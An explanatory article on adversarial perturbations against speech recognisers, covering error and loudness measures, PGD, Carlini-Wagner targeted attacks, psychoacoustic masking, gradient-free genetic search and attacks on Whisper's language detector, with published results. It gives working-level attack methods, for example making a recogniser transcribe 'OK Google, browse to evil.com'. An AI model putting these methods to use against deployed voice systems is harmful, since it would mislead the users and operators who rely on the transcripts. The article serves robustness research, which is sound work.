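# Do accurate speech recognition models remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations?

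## What counts as a small adversarial perturbation of speech?

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of recorded speech into text. Dictation software, video captions, voice assistants and call-centre transcripts all depend on it. Speech recognisers have become very accurate, and the best get about one word in a hundred wrong on clearly read English. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a recording, computed to make a recogniser err while leaving the recording sounding much the same to a listener. Researchers first produced such perturbations for programs that label images and later extended the method to speech. Judging whether accurate recognisers are still vulnerable to small perturbations requires measures of accuracy and smallness, and neither is straightforward.

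### From waveform to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a computer records the voltage at regular intervals as a series of samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech recognisers, ten seconds of speech become a list of 160,000 numbers. The perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first, sample by sample.

Words are hard to identify from raw audio samples, so speech recognisers usually convert the samples first. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. Software filters the recording and cuts it into overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency within each frame. A mel filter then gives more weight to the frequencies that carry speech, and a logarithm compresses the range of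 intensities, both roughly imitating the ear. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. A neural network takes features like these and outputs probabilities, in older designs one for every character in every frame. Finally, a decoder searches for a likely string of text. It also cleans up the raw output, which may look like "llo-ockk" if the speaker draws out the word "lock".

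Current systems still follow this outline. Cohere Transcribe, an open model (Cohere, 2026), uses an encoder network to turn the spectrogram into an internal representation of the sounds, and a decoder network to write the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the sound and the tokens before it, so one wrong word early on can cause later errors. An attacker exploits the fact that a change too faint for a listener to notice still alters the numbers in the spectrogram.

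### Counting the errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a transcript of what the speaker said, and counts the words substituted (S), the words missing (D, for deletions) and the extra words (I, for insertions). With N words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the speaker says "please lock the front door" and the recogniser writes "please clock the door". That is one substitution and one deletion in five words, a WER of 40%. If the recogniser writes "police look at the clock on the front of the door", it makes two substitutions and six insertions, which is eight errors over five words, or 160%. The rate can pass 100% because there is no limit on the number of extra words. Rates this high also occur without an attack. The *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard* reports an average of 145.71% across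 five Danish test sets for the smallest model of Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI.

WER counts all word errors equally. Dropping "not" from "do not unlock the door" gives a WER of 20%, the same as dropping "the". A transcript with a modest WER can therefore contain a serious error, while one with a WER above 100% may be gibberish that nobody would act on.

Clean error is a model's error on inputs nobody has tampered with. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most convenient source for it, a public ranking that covered 86 systems by 27 March 2026. The ranking's scoring program removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardises spelling and numbers before it counts errors, so writing "0" for "zero" is not an error. The best average on short English recordings was 5.42%, for Cohere Transcribe. The average hides a wide spread, as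 a few rows from the copy of the ranking that Cohere published on 26 March show.

| Recogniser | LibriSpeech test-clean (audiobooks) | AMI (meetings) | Average of eight test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.25% | 8.15% | 5.42% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 1.61% | 10.19% | 5.63% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.63% | 10.56% | 5.76% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2.01% | 15.95% | 7.44% |

Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* has since claimed an error rate of 1.03% on the audiobooks. "High accuracy" therefore means an error rate of 1 or 2% on people reading books aloud and roughly 8 to 16% on people talking in meetings. The audiobook figure is the relevant baseline for much of the research on attacks, because experimenters often perturb LibriSpeech recordings.

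Public scores may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open recognisers on passages where the official transcript contradicts the audio, and on recordings in which they had silenced a spoken number. In one clip from the European Parliament, the speaker audibly says "Thank you, Mr. President", but the official transcript omits the "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. According to the company's summary of the work, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, models that did this reproduced the transcript's mistakes 18 to 30% of the time. Some of the strongest models also restored the silenced number in roughly 30 to 40% of the LibriSpeech examples. This is most likely because the models have learned acoustic cues that reveal which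 test a recording belongs to. The effect on scores is limited, though, because the suspect passages make up only about 3% of the words in the parliamentary test set. Reproducing even 30% of them would lower the WER there by about one percentage point. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced private test sets as a remedy.

### Average cases and the worst case

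A recogniser with low clean error on one test set can still perform poorly elsewhere, and robustness in one respect doesn't guarantee robustness in another. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) distinguishes three kinds.

One kind of robustness is the ability to handle recordings with speakers, accents, microphones or subjects unlike those in the training data. A low WER on one dataset does not guarantee it. *Orze-ASR-3Way*, a system that combines three recognisers by a voting rule, has a WER of 1.02% on LibriSpeech test-clean but 31.04% on 300 utterances in Australian, British and American English from MInDS-14. Another kind is robustness to random noise, such as traffic, hiss or chatter. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* ranks recognisers under such conditions, from a close microphone to noisy rooms and moving talkers. Adversarial robustness is the ability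 to withstand noise that somebody has chosen in order to cause an error.

The first two concern averages and the last concerns an extreme. Write x for the recording, y for its correct transcript, f for the recogniser and δ for the noise. A test with random noise estimates

the mean of error(f(x + δ), y) over noises δ drawn at random,

whereas adversarial robustness depends on

the maximum of error(f(x + δ), y) over all noises δ no larger than some limit ε.

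Noise can have a small effect on a recogniser on average and still have a large effect in the worst case. If one noise pattern in a billion fools the recogniser, a tester who tries ten thousand random patterns will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who can calculate that pattern doesn't have to find it by chance.

Olivier and Raj tested one mid-sized multilingual Whisper model with both white noise and adversarial noise. The model's WER on their sample of LibriSpeech was 2.0% without added noise. White noise as strong as the speech, which most listeners would find very unpleasant, raised it to 52.0%. Noise computed against the model, with one hundredth of the amplitude of the speech, raised it to 61.5%.

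### How small is small?

Engineers state the relative strength of speech and noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. The calculation needs a single number for the size of a whole recording, and the usual choice is the L2 norm, ‖x‖₂: square every sample, add up the squares and take the square root. Then

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂).

A higher SNR means quieter noise. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and each additional 20 dB divides the noise's amplitude by ten. The noise has 10% of the speech's amplitude at 20 dB, about 3% at 30 dB, and 1% at 40 dB.

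An experimenter can control the loudness of a perturbation by choosing an SNR, which limits the noise to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20). The attacker may distribute this noise in any way across the recording. The other common limit uses the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single sample. An L-infinity limit of ε lets every sample change by up to ε. In tests on Whisper, Olivier and Raj used L-infinity limits of 0.005 and 0.0015, which gave average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB. On the usual scale, where a waveform runs from −1 to 1, the smaller limit lets each sample change by up to 0.15% of the maximum amplitude.

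Limits on SNR and on the L-infinity norm permit different noises, because SNR doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed over time. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second, with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05, has an L2 norm of 0.05 × √160,000 = 20. An SNR limit of 40 dB therefore allows noise with an L2 norm of up to 0.2. Spread evenly, this noise changes each sample by 0.0005 and is a very faint hiss, but packed into one millisecond, or 16 samples, it changes each by 0.05 and is a click as strong as the speech around it. Both noises have an SNR of 40 dB, but an L-infinity limit of 0.0015 would allow only the hiss.

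Whether a listener notices noise depends on more than its timing. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and speech can mask noise that would stand out in a pause. Headphones in a quiet room also reveal noise that a phone speaker in a café does not. The thresholds in the literature are therefore loose. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat 20 dB as an acceptable level of noise that does not disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as an estimate of "imperceptible". They call both thresholds approximate because human perception does not align well with norms of this kind. An attack at 35 dB adds noise with about 2% of the speech's amplitude, but it takes a listening test to find out whether anybody would notice it.

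"Small perturbation" also excludes some well-known attacks on voice systems. According to Abdullah and colleagues, these attacks include ultrasonic commands, which microphones pick up but people cannot hear, and mangled commands that sound like noise to people. A listener does not hear an ordinary recording with its words intact in either case.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Whether a perturbation succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, such as a recording of "lock" being transcribed as any other word. In a targeted attack, the output has to be one the attacker chose beforehand, such as "open". Targeted attacks are much harder, and some targets are harder than others. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that turning "lock" into "clock" may be easier than turning it into "open". In their experiments on Whisper, Olivier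 and Raj used the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. They scored untargeted attacks by the WER against what the speaker said, so a higher WER meant a more effective attack. Other studies use different criteria for success.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which measure how much its output would change for a tiny change in each audio sample. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the outputs, either the transcript alone or the transcript with its probabilities, and has to learn from repeated queries. Queries can cost money, and many of them may alert the operator. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish further levels of access, the lowest being that of a caller who knows only that somebody may be recording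 and transcribing the call. In 2020 they judged white-box attacks impractical against products such as Alexa and Siri, whose makers keep the models secret. That reasoning still holds for secret models, but it applies to less of the field than it did then. Srivastav and colleagues count 74 open-source systems among the 86 in their ranking, and anybody who downloads an open model's weights has white-box access to it.

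Attacks also differ in how the altered sound reaches the recogniser. The easiest way is as a file, which preserves each sample exactly as the attacker left it. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, which adds echo, background noise and the defects of both devices. Telephone lines and MP3 compression also discard detail, which may include a faint perturbation. Olivier and Raj delivered all their attacks on Whisper as files. They tailored most of these attacks to individual recordings, so those attacks cannot be used on a person who is still speaking. The exception was a universal perturbation, a single fixed noise computed to work on many different recordings.

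## How are the perturbations found?

Most attacks on speech recognisers use the same mathematics as training. During training, a program feeds a recording to the network and computes the loss, a number that is low when the network gives the correct transcript a high probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each of the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this for many recordings. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient for each audio sample in a recording. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the recording, either to raise the loss on the correct transcript or to lower it on a transcript the attacker chooses.

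Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two activities into one formula. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, a robust model is one that achieves

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization trains the model to lower that loss. Ordinary training omits the inner step and lowers the loss only at δ = 0. Mądry and colleagues worked on images, but the formula also applies to speech if x is a list of audio samples.

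### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (In an untargeted attack the loss goes up, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) The attacker starts from no noise, or from random noise within the limit, and computes the gradient of the loss for every sample. Each sample then moves by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss:

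δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of L).

If the new δ exceeds the limit ε, the attacker replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit, a step called projection. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process, often a hundred times or more.

A toy example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a recording has only two samples, a = 5 and b = −0.5, and the loss is 3 + ab. The model makes an error once the loss passes 5.2. Each sample may change by at most 1, and α is 0.6. The gradient of this loss is (b, a).

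| | Gradient | (a, b) after the step | (a, b) after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (5, −0.5) | 0.50 |
| Step 1 | (−0.5, 5) | (4.4, 0.1) | (4.4, 0.1) | 3.44 |
| Step 2 | (0.1, 4.4) | (5.0, 0.7) | (5.0, 0.5) | 5.50 |

At the start, the gradient is negative for a and positive for b, so the first step lowers a and raises b. Because b is now positive, raising a increases the loss, so the second step returns a to its original value. The second step also raises b to 0.7, which is 1.2 above its original value, and the projection pulls it back to 0.5. The loss is now 5.5 and the model makes an error. If the attacker had moved the full allowed distance in one step along the first gradient, they would have reached (4, 0.5), where the loss is 5.0 and the model is still right. Two more steps of PGD lead to (6, 0.5), where the loss is 6.0, the highest within the limit.

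The example uses an L-infinity limit, so the projection clips each sample separately. Under an L2 limit, the projection scales down the whole perturbation by a single factor. For example, a perturbation of (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5. With a limit of 1, the projection divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8).

The single jump is a well-known attack on image classifiers called the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried it on a speech recogniser and found that it could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss toward the target fell at first, then levelled off far too early. They attributed this to the recogniser's strong nonlinearity, which makes a gradient computed at the original recording unreliable even a short distance away.

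PGD can also stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though a different perturbation would give a higher loss. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at very different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment supports this for the small image classifiers they tested, but speech recognisers may behave differently.

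For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct answer with the target and adjusts the perturbation in the direction that lowers the loss. Olivier and Raj note that this needs further optimisation tricks to work on speech.

### Aiming at a sentence

A targeted attack on an image classifier only has to make one label from a fixed list the most probable. A speech recogniser has no list of sentences, so the attack has to control a whole sequence of symbols. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which divides audio into 50 frames a second and outputs probabilities for 28 symbols in each frame: the 26 letters, a space and a blank. Three seconds of speech allow 28¹⁵⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, sequences. The decoder turns a sequence into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks, so "aab__b" becomes "abb", where the underscore is the blank. Many sequences give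 the same sentence, because a speaker can draw out or shorten any sound, so the attacker has to decide when each letter occurs as well as get every letter right.

DeepSpeech's training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), deals with the timing by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences π that reduce to the sentence t:

Pr(t) = Σ over π of [ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … ], and loss = −log Pr(t),

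where pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the symbol πᵢ in frame i. Take two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank. Three sequences give the text "a", namely "aa" (0.16), "a_" (0.24) and "_a" (0.24), for a total of 0.64. Yet the likeliest single sequence is two blanks (0.36), which gives no text. A greedy decoder, which takes the likeliest symbol in each frame, would output nothing. A beam-search decoder, which considers several sequences together, could output "a". An attack's success can therefore depend on the decoder as well as the network.

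Ideally, the attacker would look for the quietest δ that makes the transcript equal t. But a transcript either matches or it doesn't, and a yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with the CTC loss and minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t),

while keeping the peak of the noise at least a set number of decibels below the peak of the speech. The first term keeps the noise small, the second draws the output toward the target, and c sets the balance. They began with a loose limit on the peak. Each time they found a perturbation that worked, they tightened the limit and carried on from there, until they could find no further solution.

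Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper by minimising the loss plus c · ‖δ‖₂², where δ is the perturbation and a larger c makes it quieter. They first let each sample change by up to 0.1. After each success they multiplied this limit by 0.7, up to eight times, which could reduce it to about 6% of its initial value. They also doubled the weight of the first token in the loss because they found it especially hard to change.

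Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech could produce only phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and picked ten wrong transcripts for each. They obtained the exact target transcript in all 1,000 cases. The noise peaked on average 31 dB below the speech's peak, at about 2.8% of its amplitude, and 95% of the results were between 15 and 45 dB below. Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more noise, while longer recordings were easier to attack. The researchers could also get classical music transcribed as chosen sentences, but this took louder noise (20 dB below the music) and four times as many steps.

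A second version of the loss ignored characters that already matched the target, and lowered the average noise to 38 dB below the speech. Because this version fixed one sequence of symbols in advance, it worked reliably only against a greedy decoder. A beam search often produced text that was close to the target but did not match it.

DeepSpeech is an older recurrent network, so a perfect score against it doesn't show how well the attack would work on current recognisers. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, still used the same attack method to test a defence on four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper. Their other attack was an extension of this method that accounts for human hearing.

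### Hiding the noise under the speech

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For example, a tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold of hearing for frequencies around it, with a smaller increase for frequencies further away. MP3 compression uses masking to discard detail that listeners would not hear. An attacker can compute the same thresholds from a recording and keep the added noise below them, so that the speech masks it.

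Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a toolkit that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how sounds follow one another. To make the added noise hard to hear, they calculated a hearing threshold for each frequency at each moment of the original recording. At every gradient step, they scaled the change by how much room remained below the threshold and blocked it where none was left. A setting λ controlled how many decibels the noise could exceed the threshold by. They also used forced alignment to find the timing at which the sounds of the target sentence best fit the original recording.

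The thresholds made the attack harder. Schönherr and colleagues measured success by the WER against the target sentence, so a lower WER means a more successful attack. After 500 steps without thresholds, the WER was 1.43%, but the noise was clearly audible. With thresholds and λ = 20 dB it rose to 64.29%, and forced alignment lowered it to 36.43%. It fell further, to 5%, with 1,000 steps and a looser threshold of λ = 40 dB. The paper's reported success rate of up to 98% comes from a separate test on 100 random pairs of recording and target, with as many as 5,000 steps for each. The number of failures in that test ranged from two for speech at λ = 40 dB to nine for music at λ = 0.

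Successful perturbations at λ = 20 dB had an average SNR of about 22 dB. That is well below the 30 to 40 dB that Olivier and Raj treat as imperceptible, but SNR does not account for masking. In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners with headphones transcribed original and altered recordings. Their WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. This shows that the noise did not interfere with the words, but listeners may still have heard it. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of several versions side by side. They preferred the attacks with thresholds to those without, but usually rated the original highest.

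Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, an encoder-decoder network closer in design to current recognisers. They minimised

loss toward the target + α · (average excess of the noise over the masking threshold).

Here α is a weight, unrelated to the step size in PGD. Minimising both terms from the start was difficult because loud noise is hard to bring under the threshold, so they worked in two stages. In the first, they set α to zero and used PGD with a shrinking limit on the largest change to any sample. In the second, they removed that limit and turned on the masking term. Every 20 steps they raised α if the attack was succeeding, to make the noise less audible, and every 50 steps they lowered it if the attack was failing.

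They attacked 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean, each with a different target sentence of about the same length as the original. The attack made Lingvo produce the exact target in 100% of cases. On the clean recordings, Lingvo had a WER of 4.47% but transcribed only 58.6% of them without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online for listening tests with headphones, and excluded three who failed simple control questions. Each person took one of three tests. For comparison, the tests included perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's method for the same targets.

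| Test | Clean audio | Attack with masking | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Chose the clean clip as more natural than the altered one | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a clip identical to the clean one | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant, so people who heard only one clip apparently could not tell whether it had been altered. People who could compare the two versions preferred the clean audio 66% of the time, so some of the noise was audible, and "Imperceptible" in the title is slightly too strong. But the single-clip test is more relevant to a victim who never hears the original. The paper fed all these perturbations to Lingvo as files, and none worked in its simulated rooms.

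### Searching without gradients

An attacker without the model's weights cannot run backpropagation, but can still try out noises and keep the ones that help. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. They chose it partly because they mistakenly believed that gradients could not pass through the computation of the spectrogram and the features derived from it. Carlini and Wagner computed such gradients at about the same time, and Schönherr and colleagues later wrote out the derivative of each step in their own recogniser's feature computation, from the framing of the audio to the logarithm. The genetic algorithm remains useful because it needs only the model's output probabilities.

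The search begins with a set of copies of the recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. Alzantot and colleagues confined the noise to the lowest 8 of the 16 bits that encode a sample, which limits each change to about 0.8% of the maximum amplitude. The program runs the model on every copy and scores the copy by the probability the model gives the target word. It then picks pairs of copies at random, favoring those with higher scores, and mixes the samples of each pair to make a new copy. It occasionally adds a little more random noise to the new copies, then repeats the process with them.

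The attacked model sorts one-second clips into a handful of command words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", and was about 90% accurate. In 87% of attempts, the attack made the model label a clip as a different, chosen word. In a listening test, 23 people still gave the original word in 89% of their answers and the target word in 0.6%.

Sentences are much harder for this kind of search. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech with a genetic algorithm and random two-word targets. Only 35% of attempts produced the exact target within 3,000 generations, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 100% on the same model with full sentences, though the average miss was only 2.3 characters. When an attempt came within two characters of the target, the attack switched to estimating the gradient by changing one audio sample at a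 time and measuring the effect on the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all 80,000 samples of a five-second clip in a single pass, but this method needs one query per sample, so the attack tested only 100 random samples per generation.

Attacks that search without gradients remain weak even when given an easier goal. In Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven recognisers, an untargeted version of the genetic attack added only about 8 to 20 percentage points to the WER, with noise at 20 dB, loud enough to notice. Other search strategies have the same weakness. *SirenAttack* (2019) describes a particle swarm, in which many candidate noises move toward the best found so far, and reports that this search is less efficient and leaves more noise than an attack with gradients. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), a survey, describes another evolutionary method, from 2021.

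Taori and colleagues use an algorithm that scores candidates with the CTC loss, which requires DeepSpeech's probabilities for every frame. An attacker therefore cannot compute the score for a service that returns only text, which is the case they use to motivate their work.

### Access and computing time

| Attack | Access | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on Whisper medium (Olivier and Raj) | Gradients | 200 steps, about 2 minutes on one A100 graphics processor |
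| Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech (Carlini and Wagner) | Gradients | Up to 5,000 steps, about 1 hour on one GTX 1080 Ti |
| Variant of it on Whisper medium (Olivier and Raj) | Gradients | 2,000 steps, about 25 minutes on one A100 |
| Masking attack on Kaldi (Schönherr and colleagues) | Gradients | 500 steps, under 2 minutes for 10 seconds of audio on a six-core desktop processor |
| Masking attack on Lingvo (Qin and colleagues) | Gradients | Two successive rounds of gradient steps |
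| Genetic search, single words (Alzantot and colleagues) | Output probabilities | Up to 500 generations, median 37 seconds on one Titan X |
| Genetic search, two-word phrases (Taori and colleagues) | Output probabilities | Up to 3,000 generations, plus gradient estimates near the target |

The times come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that an attacker who has the model's weights needs at most one processor and an hour to perturb a recording. Carlini and Wagner reduced their time from an hour to a few minutes per recording by processing ten at once. The attacker must repeat the computation for every new recording, but computing power is still a minor obstacle if the weights are public. If they are secret, the attacker has to use slow, noisy searches or find a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers.

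## Do the most accurate speech recognisers still fail?

Most of the recognisers in the early attack papers were mediocre by present standards. Lingvo, which Qin and colleagues attacked in 2019, got 4.47% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, more than twice the rate of Whisper Large v3. The early attacks might have worked only because the models were poor, and if so, better training would have solved the problem. Whisper was a good test of this idea because OpenAI trained it on several hundred thousand hours of varied recordings, and it copes unusually well with background noise and unfamiliar speakers.

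### Whisper under attack

Olivier and Raj attacked nine Whisper models: four that transcribe only English (marked ".en" in the table) and five multilingual ones. They took 75 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean and used PGD to compute a separate untargeted perturbation for each, with an SNR limit of 35 or 40 dB. (Their description of the set-up gives the louder limit as 30 dB, but their results all refer to 35.) They also tested the models with white noise as strong as the speech (0 dB). For comparison, they ran the same tests on a recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open toolkit. It resembles Whisper in design but was trained only on LibriSpeech.

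| Recogniser | Parameters (millions) | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 35 dB | Attack, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 39 | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Whisper base.en | 74 | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| Whisper small.en | 244 | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Whisper medium.en | 769 | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 39.3% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
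| Whisper base | 74 | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 165 | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |

Whisper large had a WER of 1.6% on the clean recordings. White noise at 0 dB raised it to 32.6%, and adversarial noise at 40 dB, with a hundredth of the white noise's amplitude, raised it to 34.1%. Louder adversarial noise, at 35 dB, raised it to 45.3%, which Olivier and Raj consider unsatisfactory even for video captions.

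Whisper's extra training data made it much better than the SpeechBrain model at handling random noise, but hardly any better at handling adversarial noise. Whisper small is somewhat larger than the SpeechBrain model and has a similar error rate on clean speech, but OpenAI trained it on roughly 700 times as many hours of speech. Under white noise, the WER is 52.0% for Whisper and 89.1% for SpeechBrain. Under attack at 40 dB, it is 61.5% for Whisper and 63.2% for SpeechBrain.

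Larger models do make fewer errors under attack. At 40 dB the multilingual tiny model had a WER of 96.1%, while the large model, with 40 times as many parameters, had a WER of 34.1%. But the large model's error was much lower to begin with, so it still rose about 21-fold, compared with 17-fold for tiny. This benefit also shrinks as models grow. Doubling the parameters from medium to large lowered the WER at 40 dB by less than five points. Judging by the large model's results at 35 and 40 dB, an attacker could cancel that gain by making the noise about 2 dB louder, which increases its amplitude by a little over a quarter.

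Seventy-five recordings from this test set last only about nine minutes, so the difference between 1.5% and 1.6% in the clean column is not meaningful. However, sampling error cannot explain a rise from 1.6% to 34.1%. The figures under attack are lower bounds on the worst case, because PGD can stop at a local maximum.

Under the L-infinity limits, the large model's WER was 38.8% at 0.0015 and 49.2% at 0.005. Olivier and Raj put the average SNR for the smaller limit at 49 dB, which would suggest an attack that is both quieter and more damaging, but that figure may be too high. In speech with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05, noise at the 0.0015 limit in every sample would have an SNR of only about 30 dB.

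### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

Olivier and Raj ran the targeted attack on only 17 recordings because it takes much longer to compute, so the success rates are imprecise. The large model produced the target sentence for 14 of the 17 (82.4%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59 to 94%. Whisper small appeared to be the hardest to attack, with the attack succeeding on 9 recordings, but its interval of about 31 to 74% overlaps with the large model's.

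Together, the four English-only models produced the target in 60 of 68 attempts, compared with 47 of 68 for the multilingual models of the same sizes. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. The difference is suggestive, but the 68 attempts in each group are not independent, because every model was tested on the same 17 recordings. The SpeechBrain model produced the target every time.

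The results also don't match the stated success criterion. Olivier and Raj write that they count a targeted attack as successful only if the SNR is above 30 dB, but the successful attacks averaged 29.5 dB for the medium multilingual model and 26.6 dB for the large one. The counts for these two models must therefore include some attacks that miss the limit. At 26.6 dB the noise has almost 5% of the speech's amplitude, compared with about 1% for the English-only models. An attacker can make the large model write a chosen sentence, but the noise is several times stronger than the noise that spoils its transcripts in the untargeted test, and a listener is more likely to hear it.

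### Confusing Whisper about the language

Multilingual Whisper models identify the language of a recording before they transcribe it, unless the user specifies the language. The language detector is a classifier, so it is much easier to attack than the transcript. Olivier and Raj used only 30 steps of PGD to push its choice toward English, Tagalog or Serbian. The signal-to-noise ratio was 45 dB, which means the noise had about 0.6% of the speech's amplitude.

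They tested Whisper medium on 100 sentences in each of seven languages from Common Voice. The damage depended on how much training data Whisper had in the language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little, the WER rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the spoken language and the one the detector was made to choose. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the WER could reach 75% or more. For English and Italian, which had the most data, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. Making the detector choose English for English speech had no effect, as expected.

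Olivier and Raj also computed a universal version, a single 30-second noise that pushed the detector toward Serbian. They fitted it to 70 sentences, ten from each language, and then added it to other sentences. At about 40 dB it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages. This increase is smaller than the tailored noise could produce, but the attacker has to compute the universal noise only once. An operator who knows the language in advance can bypass the detector by setting the language by hand, but a service that accepts uploads in any language can't do this.

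### Do other designs hold up better?

Whisper is an encoder-decoder built from Transformers, which relate every part of a recording to every other part. Other recognisers use recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process the recording in order and carry forward a summary of what came before. Some have no decoder and use the CTC method to get text directly from the encoder's output. Wav2Vec2 is a Transformer encoder with self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled speech.

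In 2022, before Whisper came out, Olivier and Raj compared seven such recognisers, all trained on LibriSpeech. Their main targeted attack was Carlini and Wagner's, run for 5,000 steps on each of 100 recordings. For each recording, they chose as the target whichever of three sentences was closest in length to the true transcript.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Exact target produced | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
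| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.15% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5.88% | 100% | 40 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 base, tuned on 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 35 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 base, tuned on 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 35 dB |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 2.85% | 100% | 32 dB |

The attack succeeded every time on the Transformer and Wav2Vec2 models, including the three most accurate recognisers in the comparison, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of 32 to 40 dB. It was much less effective on the older LSTM models. It failed in a third of cases on the LSTM encoder-decoder and needed an SNR of 14 dB, where the noise has about 20% of the speech's amplitude and anybody would hear it. The version of the attack that hides noise under the speech had almost identical success rates, with SNRs that differed by up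 to 3 dB.

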